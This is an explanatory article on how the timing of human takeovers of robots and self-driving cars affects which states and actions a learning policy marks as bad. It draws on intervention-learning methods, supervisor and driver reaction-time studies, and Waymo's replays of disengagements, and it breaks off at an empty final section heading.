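# Early and late human takeovers: which states and actions a learning system marks as bad

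## What a takeover records and what it leaves out

A takeover is the moment when control of a robot or vehicle passes from its software to the person supervising it. Many machines that run on learned software act on their own while a supervisor watches, ready to steer or stop them. Engineers log each run and train the next version of the software on it, reasoning that a supervisor who took over had either seen something go wrong or expected it to. When the supervisor is reacting to a mistake, the log includes that mistake, sometimes long before the takeover. But a supervisor who foresees a mistake may take over before it happens, and then the log contains no mistake. The learning system has to tell these cases apart to work out which states and actions to treat as bad, and the log contains little information for doing so.

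### States, actions and rewards

Work on takeovers uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard account. At each discrete time step, the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it is in a new state. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the latest camera image, and the action might be a steering angle. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it.

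The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In the robots discussed here, it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network so that it picks different actions.

A reward is a number that the system receives after each action, and it defines the task. In the chapter's example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward can be −1 whenever the pole falls and zero the rest of the time. The system aims for the largest total over the whole future, so an action that brings no immediate penalty can still be bad. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ at 0.9, a penalty of −1 counts as about −0.39 if it is ten steps away and about −0.05 if it is thirty steps away.

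The value function puts these pieces together. The value of a state is the discounted total that the system can expect if it starts there and the policy goes on acting:

V(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … , starting from state s

A second version, Q(s, a), also fixes the first action, so it gives the value of taking that action in that state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. All these values depend on the policy being followed. A spot near the top of a stair has a poor value under a policy that will drive on and a much better one under a person who will brake, and a takeover replaces the policy with the person partway through an episode.

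In the pole example, the −1 arrives when the pole falls, but the push that made the fall inevitable may have come many steps earlier. Deciding which earlier actions to blame for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem. A supervised robot often has even less information, because nobody has specified a reward for it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) models the task without a reward, and the robot learns only from what the supervisor does and when.

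### How a log becomes training data

Behaviour cloning, the oldest way to learn from a person, trains a policy on recorded demonstrations to reproduce the person's action in each state. Small errors carry the robot into states that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. Spencer and colleagues point out that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the trajectory's length. DAgger, a method from 2011, reduces this to linear growth by letting the policy drive while an expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. Supplying these actions is tiring, and they do not steer the robot while it is moving. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) instead lets the supervisor take control at any time and trains the policy on the stretches that the supervisor drove.

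In Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide to the company's LeRobot software, the operator watches the policy run and pauses it when failure is imminent. The operator then steers the robot by remote control back to a good state, demonstrates the correct behaviour from there, and hands control back. This can happen several times in one episode. The software records both the policy's actions and the operator's, and the engineers train the policy further on the combined data, then repeat the process. The software records no frames during the pause, so the frames do not show how long the operator waited between stopping the robot and steering it. The guide tells operators to step in when the robot is about to make an irreversible mistake, when it hesitates, or when it strays from the expected path. It does not tell them to note whether they acted on a prediction, as in the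 first case, or on something already visible, as in the last.

Researchers differ on what else a log should hold. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, record for each step the state, the action, whether a takeover begins there, and a number for how much error the supervisor was tolerating at the time. The machine can record the first three automatically, but the supervisor supplies the fourth, on the assumption that people can tell afterwards roughly how late they were. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, ask for more: who was in control in each stretch, what triggered the takeover, how the episode ended, and both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. These two actions differ during a takeover, so a log of only executed actions omits what the policy would have done. Gao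 and colleagues also insist that an episode that succeeds after a takeover still counts as assisted. Similarly, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system that excludes any success following a takeover when it estimates the value of the policy's earlier actions.

Most takeovers supply two pieces of information. Their timing is evidence that the supervisor objected to where things stood or were heading, and the supervisor's actions afterwards show what to do instead. A bare emergency stop supplies only the timing. An intermediate case is what Gao and colleagues call a protective withdrawal, in which the operator only pulls the robot away from danger. The log then contains human actions, but a policy that copied them would learn to retreat without getting any closer to finishing the task.

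Spencer and colleagues prove that yes-or-no feedback, such as a record of emergency stops, is enough to train a policy that avoids states the supervisor would reject nearly as well as the best achievable policy, provided that each round of training uses all the data collected so far. A policy that learns only from the supervisor's recoveries may copy them almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. That is a good argument for also using the timing of takeovers. But the proof does not address whether the labels are correct. If the wrong steps are labelled bad, the theorem guarantees a policy that is very good at avoiding the wrong things, and when the supervisor only stops the vehicle, the data contain no corrective driving to offset those labels.

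### The timeline of a failure

Robots usually fail gradually. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) describes how this typically happens. One mistimed grasp nudges the arm into an unfamiliar position, the next action makes matters worse, and within a few steps the robot can no longer recover. Four points in this sequence matter for labelling.

The **error step** is the step at which the policy takes the action that leads toward failure. A departure from the plan is not always an error. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, counts a change as more than normal variation only if the robot's own action caused it, it affects the task, and the robot can no longer complete the task by simply carrying on. By this standard, nudging a cup that the gripper can still pick up is not an error. Some failures, such as a slow drift, have no single error step, and naming one is a simplification. In the model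 that Zhu and colleagues use, the supervisor adds up small penalties over a window of recent steps and takes over when the sum passes a threshold. With a window of 30 steps, a takeover at step 35 reflects everything since step 5.

The **visible error** is the first step at which an observer could see that something has gone wrong. It may come well after the error step, because a slightly wrong heading looks right until the robot has travelled some distance.

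The **last recoverable step** is the last one from which some course of action still avoids failure. *RoboRecover* (2026) calls a disturbed state recoverable if some other policy could still complete the original task from it, so recoverability depends partly on who is available to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) located the last recoverable step in simulated runs. They saved snapshots every few steps, restored each one, and replayed the rest of the run several times with small random disturbances, either letting the policy continue or running a fixed recovery manoeuvre first. They took the last recoverable step to be the last snapshot from which the better option succeeded at least half the time, on a deliberately cautious estimate. In one failed run, step 48 met this threshold and step 56, the next snapshot, did not. Of 66 failed runs by one policy, only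 14 contained any recoverable snapshot when the policy had to continue unaided, compared with 34 when the recovery manoeuvre was also available. The last recoverable step therefore depends on the skill of whoever takes over, and finding it required a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, which the log of a physical robot does not allow.

The **failure** is the harmful outcome, such as a collision, a dropped object, or a fall. A successful takeover prevents it, so its place on the timeline is a prediction of when it would have happened.

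A takeover is anticipatory if it happens before the error is visible and reactive if it happens afterward. The lag is the number of steps from the error step to a takeover that follows it. The lead is the number of steps from the takeover to the failure it prevented.

The log contains only one of these quantities, the time of the takeover. In the notation of *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses every action before a time T and the expert chooses every action from T onward. The other quantities have to be inferred. Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region of acceptable behaviour, in which case the takeover time would identify the error step. But people are less consistent than this. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that they tend to step in when the robot's progress stalls, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction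 Timing* (2026) found that many corrections came very late.

### Four supervisors at a doorway

Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway beside a descending staircase. It approaches correctly in steps 0 to 19, then turns the wrong way at step 20. The turn looks like an ordinary adjustment until step 25, when the error becomes visible. A supervisor can save the robot as late as step 34, but if nobody does, it falls down the stairs at step 38. Four supervisors each watch an identical run and take over at different times.

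| Takeover at step | Steps driven by the policy | Kind of takeover | Lag | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0–16 | Anticipatory, before the error | None | 21 |
| 22 | 0–21 | Anticipatory, after the error | 2 | 16 |
| 30 | 0–29 | Reactive | 10 | 8 |
| 34 | 0–33 | Reactive, at the last recoverable step | 14 | 4 |

The supervisor who takes over at step 17 prevents the error. This person may have seen the robot misjudge the same doorway before. The policy's part of the log contains seventeen steps of sound driving but not the wrong turn it would have made three steps later. The policy would still make that turn tomorrow, because the takeover alone does not change the network.

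The supervisor at step 22 also takes over before anything looks wrong, but the robot has already turned by then. This makes the takeover anticipatory by the definition above, even though its log contains the error, two steps from the end. The term describes what the supervisor could see, whether or not the mistake had already happened. Readers who take "anticipatory" to mean "before the error" will look for the bad action in the wrong place.

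If the supervisor takes over at step 30 or 34, the log contains the wrong turn and some of what follows as the robot heads for the stair, with more of it at step 34. The timing also changes what the supervisor demonstrates. A supervisor who takes over at step 17 demonstrates three steps of approach, which the policy already handles well, and then the turn at the doorway, which it gets wrong. One who takes over at step 34 demonstrates how to get away from the edge of a stair. Zhao and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, in which an early takeover uses part of the expert's effort on behaviour the policy has already mastered, and a late one can miss part of what the policy needs to learn.

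In the three runs where the error occurs, lag and lead add up to 18, the distance from the wrong turn to the fall. A reader who knew that distance and either lag or lead could work out the other, but the log contains none of these values, only 17, 22, 30 and 34.

### Two ways for the labels to go wrong

Marking a state or action means labeling it as bad in the training data, so that the policy learns to avoid it. One possible error is marking a harmless precursor, which is a state that often comes before trouble but isn't a mistake and may be necessary for the task. Steps 0 to 19 are all harmless precursors, because a robot has to approach a doorway to pass through it. A policy that learned to avoid the approach would keep the robot from falling down the stair, but would also keep it from getting through the door.

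A takeover can also leave the error unmarked. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path until a human takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot may learn to avoid trees but keep veering, and the supervisor will then have to keep stepping in until a takeover comes early enough to show it how to stay on the path. The doorway robot would likewise learn to avoid the edge of the stair but keep turning towards it.

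Both mistakes can occur in the same data. In a car-racing simulation, Spencer and colleagues used a trained network in place of the human supervisor, and it often scored similar-looking states very differently. Some bad states got good labels, some good states got bad ones, and the learner's performance stopped improving.

Whether the system marks states or actions also matters here. At step 20 the robot is in front of the doorway, where it should be, and only the turn is wrong. Marking the action counts against that turn, while marking the state counts against standing in front of the doorway, whatever the robot does next.

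For the takeovers at steps 22, 30 and 34, marking more of the log makes the marks more likely to include the wrong turn, but they also include more of the approach. At step 17 the policy has made no error yet, so every mark on its seventeen steps falls on something harmless, and marking more of them doesn't help.

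## When people step in

The right labels depend on which of the four supervisors at the doorway was watching, so an engineer with a real log needs some idea of which one it was. Robotics researchers have tried to infer this from recorded takeovers, where they have to estimate afterwards when the trouble began. Driving researchers have an easier task because they can introduce the error themselves in a simulator and measure how long the driver takes to respond.

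### Stepping in after a stall

In the human study in *Q-OIL*, eight people who knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a collection of pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched the arm from two camera angles while it learned, and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of the steps.

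Because everything happened in simulation, the researchers could train a separate expert policy for each task and use its value functions, V\* and Q\*, to score what the participants had seen. These tasks give a reward only for success, so V\*, which is roughly γ raised to the number of steps the expert would still need, measures how close the robot is to success. The researchers scored the robot's current action by dividing its Q\* by the Q\* of the best available action. This ratio was nearly the same in states where people took over and in states where they did not. Progress over the preceding k steps, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), did differ, with people taking over after V\* had levelled off or dropped, for every participant and every task.

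The researchers turned the finding into a simple model of a supervisor:

Pr(takeover at step t) = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

If the robot has gained less than δ over the last k steps, the supervisor takes over with probability α. If it has gained more, the probability is β. The researchers tried every k from 1 to 32 and a range of values for δ, kept the pair that best predicted the participants' takeovers, and used that pair for all people and tasks. They set α and β from how often the participants had stepped in.

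Under this rule, the lag depends on the length k and on how the robot fails. Suppose the doorway robot gets one step closer to its goal at every step until the wrong turn and one step farther away at every step after it, with δ just above zero. With k at 10, the losses cancel the gains at step 25, and the supervisor becomes likely to take over five steps after the wrong turn. With k at 20, this happens at step 30. If the robot stood still after the turn instead, the lag would double in both cases. The takeover at step 17 has no cause in this model, because the robot is advancing well at that point. It can only be one of the occasional takeovers that β allows for.

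The rule predicts individual takeovers better than the other two rules do, but not very well. On held-out data, people intervened at 17.5% of the steps it flagged, and it flagged 60.6% of all the steps where they intervened. A rule based on the quality of the current action scored 11.4% and 44.9%, and a random rule that fired as often as participants intervened scored 8.4% on both measures. A stall therefore roughly doubles the chance of an intervention, but more than four in five flagged steps passed without one. The researchers also describe the data they tuned the rule on as held out, so it is unclear whether the two sets were separate.

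The researchers also checked whether training with a simulated supervisor would lead to the same conclusions as training with real people. Four participants supervised the training of six learning algorithms on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. When they repeated this with simulated supervisors, the progress-based one produced the same ranking as the people did (a Spearman correlation of 1.0), while one that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But two of the six were versions of the paper's own algorithm, and two others failed to learn within the time allowed when real people supervised them, so small differences may have decided some places in the ranking. The match is a good reason to use the progress-based rule for comparing algorithms,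 but it is much weaker evidence that the rule puts takeovers at the right steps.

Part of the contrast between stalls and bad actions comes from how the researchers measured them. Q\* assumes that an expert carries on after the action, so a single bad action usually sets progress back by only the few steps needed to undo it. With γ at 0.99, an action that wastes two steps has a ratio of 0.98, compared with 1 for a perfect action. These small losses add up over a longer stretch, so progress is the more sensitive measure regardless of what people are attending to.

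The setting may also have favoured late takeovers. Nothing real could break, which removed one of the main reasons to step in early, and all eight participants knew how to rescue a robot arm by remote control. The researchers say that, after an introduction to the protocol, participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the introduction used similar words, the study partly measured how well participants followed instructions.

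Even so, a takeover in the same data was not a reliable sign that the robot's current action was bad. The human's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30% of the periods of human control left the arm farther from its goal than before. A labelling rule that marked only the overridden action as bad would often mark one that was no worse than its replacement.

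### Stepping in on a prediction

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that a person supervising a real robot has to guess what it will do next when deciding whether to step in, unless an interface displays its planned path. In their example, a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Most people would step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar. They would be less likely to step in if the jar were plastic, even if they expected the same collision.

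The model has a term for each of these considerations:

Pr(takeover, given s and a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q(s, a′) − c)

Here a is the action the supervisor would take, a′ is the action they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The overall chance of a takeover is an average over the actions the supervisor might choose, weighted toward better ones.

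Suppose steering away is worth 0, the supervisor thinks the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the jar, and c is 1. If breaking the glass jar is worth −6, the robot's expected action is worth −3 and the chance of a takeover is Φ(2), or about 98%. If knocking over the plastic jar is worth −1, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. The supervisor's forecast is the same in both cases, so the timing of takeovers can change with the stakes even if the robot's behaviour doesn't.

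MILE has to learn what a supervisor expects the robot to do, since nobody records it. One neural network represents the policy and another represents the supervisor's expectations. Training adjusts both networks until they account for the steps where the supervisor took over and those where the supervisor did not.

In the progress model, the error comes before the takeover, somewhere in the stretch where the robot stopped making progress. In MILE, the action the supervisor feared is the one the takeover replaced, so the log may not contain it. For example, a doorway supervisor who knew the robot's habits would take over at step 20, just as it was about to turn, and the policy's part of the log would be steps 0 to 19, all of them harmless. An engineer who assumed the progress model would mark some of those steps as mistakes. MILE does not fully explain the takeover at step 17 either. It compares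 single actions, and the robot's next action at step 17 is sound, so a supervisor who steps in there is looking more than one action ahead.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model on ten people supervising a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a rule that always predicted none, and better than a neural network trained to classify them. They did not compare it with a progress-based rule, so the result does not show which of those two models is right. The model also assumes that supervisors know accurately how the policy fails, and these participants had a fair idea because they had watched three runs of it beforehand. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model leaves out people who wait for a recoverable failure before they take control.

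A larger data set suggests that people use other cues too. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* draws on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched a real robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, predicted the timing of corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. The researchers conclude that people judge the motion leading up to a correction as well as the current moment. But both models received that history, so the comparison mainly shows that people use several cues.

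When the researchers stopped using the arm's distance from the goal to predict corrections, prediction improved for those made in the first 90% of the movement. This is surprising if people step in based on progress, but the likely reason is that the arm in this study did not get stuck. It moved smoothly towards a hole, sometimes the wrong one, and because all the holes were on one board, moving towards the wrong hole could also bring it closer to the right one. A supervisor waiting for the arm to stall would have had no reason to step in until the shape was almost in place.

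### How long drivers take

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured the lag directly. Twenty people sat in a simulator while a car steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. At some point the steering developed a fault and the car began to drift without any alert. The sharpest faults would have taken it off the road in a little over two seconds and the gentlest in nearly twenty. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Here the start of the fault is the error step, the reaction time is the lag, and the time left before the car would have crossed the road's edge is the lead.

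If drivers had a fixed reaction time, the lag would be the same for every fault. If they waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge, the lead would be the same. They did something in between. For every extra second that a fault allowed, the lag grew by about 0.64 seconds and the lead by about 0.36. The line that Mole and colleagues fitted to their data gives these averages:

| Time from fault to road edge | Lag | Lead |
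|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For a policy that acts ten times a second, the lag ranges from 11 to 58 steps, even though the people, simulator and bend were the same. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short time. The supervisor in Zhu and colleagues' model adds up penalties in much the same way.

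The lag also varied considerably when the fault was the same. About 61% of the variation in timing was between trials by the same driver, and about 35% was between drivers. An engineer who estimated a separate lag for each supervisor would therefore still miss most of the variation. Drivers took over slightly later, and probably less consistently, when they were also listening for target letters in a stream of speech. In 2.5% of trials, drivers took over before the fault had begun. The researchers could discard those trials because they knew when each fault started, but in an ordinary log such a takeover looks like any other.

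These lags are probably shorter than they would be on a real road. The participants knew that faults were coming, had no traffic to deal with and kept their eyes ahead. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that surprise adds about a second to a driver's response when the car asks them to take over.

Many driving studies measure how quickly people respond to a car's request to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports an average reaction time of 3.12 seconds among 30 drivers in a simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect reaction time, although other studies have found slower responses when the situation is less urgent. These experiments measure time from the request, so an engineer who used three seconds as the lag between the car's mistake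 and the person's response would be assuming that the car asked for help at the moment it made the mistake.

Real cars can request a takeover much later than that. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars did so on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane, while a typical driver needs about 2.7 seconds to respond. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly respond too late. If a takeover did keep one of these cars in its lane, the driver had probably been watching the road and acted on their own judgement.

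Work on prompted takeovers helps explain what drivers respond to. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the first seconds after a takeover using data from 41 drivers in a simulator. One cue in the model is looming, the rate at which an object ahead grows in the driver's field of view. The model also includes errors in judging distance and a delay between deciding and acting, and all of these can change from moment to moment in the same driver. A sideways drift on an empty road produces little looming, so a supervisor may well notice it later than an equally serious approach towards an obstacle.

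Time pressure changes what people decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, gave drivers suggestions from an automated system and varied how long they had to respond. Drivers with more than 3.5 seconds made close to the best choice given the system's accuracy. Those with less time tended to make the cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the system suggested. A hurried takeover is therefore weaker evidence that the policy was about to do something wrong.

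### Variation between supervisors and over time

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working through 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent that they could pause or override. Users often stepped in when the agent was stuck or repeating itself, much as the *Q-OIL* participants did. But some stopped it before it could make a mistake, especially one they could not undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. These users had learned from previous failures what to expect, so the reason for a takeover may be in the log of an earlier attempt.

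Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups. One group rarely stepped in. Another stepped in selectively and relatively early, then handed control back. A third stepped in often and rather late, alternating with the agent. The fourth stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. The measure of lateness is rough because it averages the positions of all the steps the human took, so someone who took over halfway through and never handed control back would score as late on that measure alone. The researchers also chose the number of groups in advance, and twenty people are few to divide into four. Still, the users' habits differed enough that pooling everyone's takeovers would mix several kinds of timing.

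How often a robot succeeds also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real arm that was set to succeed in either 75% or 25% of its attempts. When the arm moved in a way that people could follow, they corrected the better robot with 14% to 16% of its path still to go, and the worse one with only 4% to 5% left. The researchers had predicted that people would trust the better robot and correct it later. People failed to correct 11% of the worse robot's failures, compared with 3% of the better one's, but they interrupted 10% of the better robot's successful attempts and only 2% of the worse one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

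Each participant saw a robot at only one level of performance, so the experiment does not show what happens when a supervisor watches a robot improve. But if the pattern carries over, the lag will shrink as training succeeds, and more of the takeovers will happen when the robot has made no error. An engineer who estimated the lag from the first round of training and kept using it would mark steps too far back in later rounds, when more of those steps are likely to be harmless.

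## Judging whether a recorded takeover was early or late

The average lag is a poor guide to any single takeover, because the same person can respond to the same fault at very different times. To classify a takeover as early or late, an engineer needs evidence from that run. A log that records more than the time of the switch provides some of this evidence, and a simulator can provide some of the rest.

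### What to record

Gao and colleagues recommend dividing each episode into the stretch before the takeover, the takeover itself, and the stretch after the policy resumes. Otherwise an engineer may attribute a person's recovery to the policy.

The log should also include the actions that the policy proposed during the takeover. If nobody stored them, an engineer can compute them later by running the policy on the recorded camera images and sensor readings. This works only with the version of the policy that was driving at the time, so the log should record which version that was.

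Another useful entry is the trigger, the input that made control pass to the person. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) sorts 308 cases in which drivers ended automated driving while closing in on the vehicle ahead. The driver braked in 209 of them, pressed the accelerator in 15, and steered without touching a pedal in 18. In another 54 cases the only input came more than two seconds before the switch, and in 12 there was no input from ten seconds before the switch to two seconds after. A driver who presses the accelerator probably thinks the car is being too cautious, which is a different complaint from a braking driver's. In the 66 cases with no input close to the switch, about a fifth of the total, the pedal and steering data do not show why the driver took over or when they decided to.

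The supervisor's purpose matters because people can make the same movement for different reasons. An operator who pulls a robot arm backward may be undoing a mistake or just making room. A takeover may also have nothing to do with the policy's choices, for example if a camera has frozen. Gao and colleagues advise engineers to separate faulty recordings from real task failures before labelling. Zhu and colleagues ask supervisors for a rough estimate of their own delay, but the methods below do not need one.

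### What the supervisor does first

TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues' method, uses two cues in the expert's first few actions after a takeover to judge whether the robot asked for help at a good time. The robot's software monitors the features that the policy computes from images and instructions, and measures how far they depart from the pattern in successful demonstrations. When this distance exceeds a threshold γ, the robot asks for help, and an expert takes control and finishes the episode.

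A takeover was probably late if the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, for example by pulling back an arm that was moving forward. This suggests that the robot had already gone wrong. The takeover was probably early if the expert's actions stay close to those the policy proposes for the same observations throughout the opening block of actions, since the policy could probably have handled that stretch alone.

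Zhao and colleagues combine the cues into a score y and use it to adjust the threshold for later episodes:

y = +1 if the expert reverses the robot's motion

y = −1 if there is no reversal and the policy agrees with the expert

y = 0 otherwise

new γ = old γ × exp(−βy)

If the expert had to undo something first, the takeover counts as a reversal, even if the policy then agreed with the expert. The constant β sets the size of the adjustment. If β is 0.1, a reversal lowers the threshold by just under 10%, so the robot asks for help sooner, and agreement raises it by just over 10%. One reversal and one agreement cancel exactly, so the threshold stops drifting when the two are equally common. Early and late requests are then in balance, but individual requests can still come at the wrong time.

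An engineer can use the same score, without the threshold, to classify human takeovers. In the doorway example, the supervisor stepped in at step 17. Suppose the opening block is three steps long. In steps 17 to 19 the supervisor keeps driving towards the door, as the policy would have. There is no reversal and the two agree, so y is −1 and the takeover counts as early. With a block of five steps, the comparison would include step 20, where the policy proposes the wrong turn. The two would disagree there, so y would be 0 and the rule would not classify the takeover. The rule can therefore detect an early takeover only if the supervisor steps in at least one full block before the error.

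The supervisor takes over at step 30 and backs the robot away from the stair, so y is +1 and the takeover counts as late. From this, the engineer can infer that the policy's part of the log probably contains a mistake, but not that the mistake happened ten steps before the takeover.

This rule can misjudge takeovers that follow a stall. The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and a stationary robot has no motion to reverse. If the supervisor then does something the policy would not have done, y is 0, even though the trouble began well before the takeover. The rule can even classify a late takeover as early. Suppose a gripper misses a cup and stops, and the supervisor takes over and tries the grasp again. If the policy was about to do the same, the supervisor's action matches the policy's and reverses nothing, so the rule classifies the takeover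 as early even though the missed grasp is in the log.

An early takeover can also be mistaken for a late one. A supervisor who steps in early may first back the robot up to get a better view, and the recording then shows a reversal. This is one reason to record the purpose of a correction. A supervisor may also disagree with a policy that was doing nothing wrong, simply by approaching the door along a slightly different line. If the supervisor only triggers an emergency stop, there are no human actions to compare with the policy's, so neither reversal nor disagreement is available as a cue.

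Zhao and colleagues also tested how much takeover timing affects training. In a simulated task, a robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place, but the object lay at an angle that the policy had not seen in training. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and the researchers trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions from each. Success after training rose from 42% with an immediate takeover to 78% with a takeover at step 80, probably because much of the data from an immediate takeover shows the expert opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

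Because the takeover steps were fixed in advance, this experiment shows that timing matters but does not test the cues. The evidence for the cues comes from two tasks, where policies did better after training when the threshold adapted than when it stayed fixed. On what appears to be the same drawer task, the full method reached 66%, well above the 42% from complete demonstrations but below the 78% from the best fixed step. Requests based on the cues may therefore not have come at the best moment.

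In all these simulations, a scripted expert replaced the human, and the researchers assumed that it could finish the task from wherever it took over. To compare the method with human-gated training, they approximated a person with a rule that took over only after a failure, which assumes that people are always late. The method also did best on a real robot that plugged in a cable, though the researchers report selected sequences of 30 trials for each method. None of these experiments tested the cues against known error times. Because the robot decided when to ask for help, the experiments also don't show how well the cues work when a person decides when to take over.

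### Replaying the run without the takeover

A more direct approach is to simulate what would have happened if nobody had taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo does this for disengagements, its term for any time automated driving switches off.

The simulation starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software and works out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. A program then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.

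An overlap in the replay does not prove that a collision would have happened, because the other road users were reacting to what the human driver did. In Waymo's example, the software starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and resumes speed. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives into it, because that vehicle's driver had no reason to brake in reality. When Waymo finds such an overlap, it replaces the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision, then checks again.

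Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact when replayed in simulation. Over those miles and another 65,000 without an operator, the company counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. In 27 of the simulated contacts, the operator had prevented any real contact. In the other two, a real contact occurred, but the simulated one was worse.

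The 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of Waymo's disengagements, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements. An engineer who treated a takeover as informative only when the replay ends in contact would therefore get very few marks. The low share of contacts does not mean that the operators were nearly always wrong to step in, because Waymo counts every switch to manual driving, and only a tiny fraction of them had to do with safety.

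Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that replays can be wrong in both directions. A real driver might have avoided a simulated collision, or might have been distracted and caused one that didn't happen in the simulation. In one replay, a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road hits the stationary Waymo car at 29 miles per hour. That result depends on Waymo's assumption that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues suggest that a range of responses with probabilities could be better. An engineer could then give an uncertain takeover a weaker label.

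In a replay of the doorway example from step 17, the robot continues its approach, turns the wrong way at step 20 and falls at step 38. The wrong turn comes after the takeover, so the takeover was early, with a lead of 21 steps. In a replay from step 30, the robot falls after 8 steps. The wrong turn is already in the recorded part of the run, so this takeover was late. The replay measures the lead directly, but someone still has to look through the run to find the turn.

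Replay is better at confirming late takeovers than early ones, because early takeovers need longer replays and a simulation becomes less reliable the further it runs from the recorded events. A ten-step replay would include the fall after a takeover at step 30 but not the one after a takeover at step 17, so the engineer might conclude that the earlier supervisor had stepped in unnecessarily.

Some companies now use world models, learned simulators that generate video of what a car's camera would see. The usual method is to give the model the recording up to a certain moment and a different path for the car. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that this leaves out what the car recorded afterwards. If a red car pulled out of a side street a second later, the earlier frames may not show it, so the model can generate a realistic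 video in which the red car never appears. In their notation, the model samples from p(Y | H, a′), where H is the earlier recording, a′ is the new path and Y is the resulting video. The correct distribution also depends on F⁺, the recording of what happened next.

Researchers tested two world models in a driving simulator that could rerun the same scene with a different path, so they had the correct answer for comparison. Both models often left out events that should have remained. Results improved much more when the researchers projected the later recording into the new camera view and used the model only to fill the gaps. An engineer who replays a takeover should therefore keep and use the recording made while the human was driving. The method assumes that other road users do not react to the changed path, which is reasonable for about a second but not for a long lead time.

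Before relying on a replay, an engineer should check that it matches the log. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved states in their robot simulator with the same random settings, and the arm repeated its recorded movements exactly every time. In a stricter test with the random disturbances switched off, however, the policy's observations did not match in runs with simulated sensor noise, and the researchers had to redo those runs. For a takeover, an engineer can make the same check by replaying the steps the policy controlled and comparing them with the log.

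### Searching for the last recoverable step

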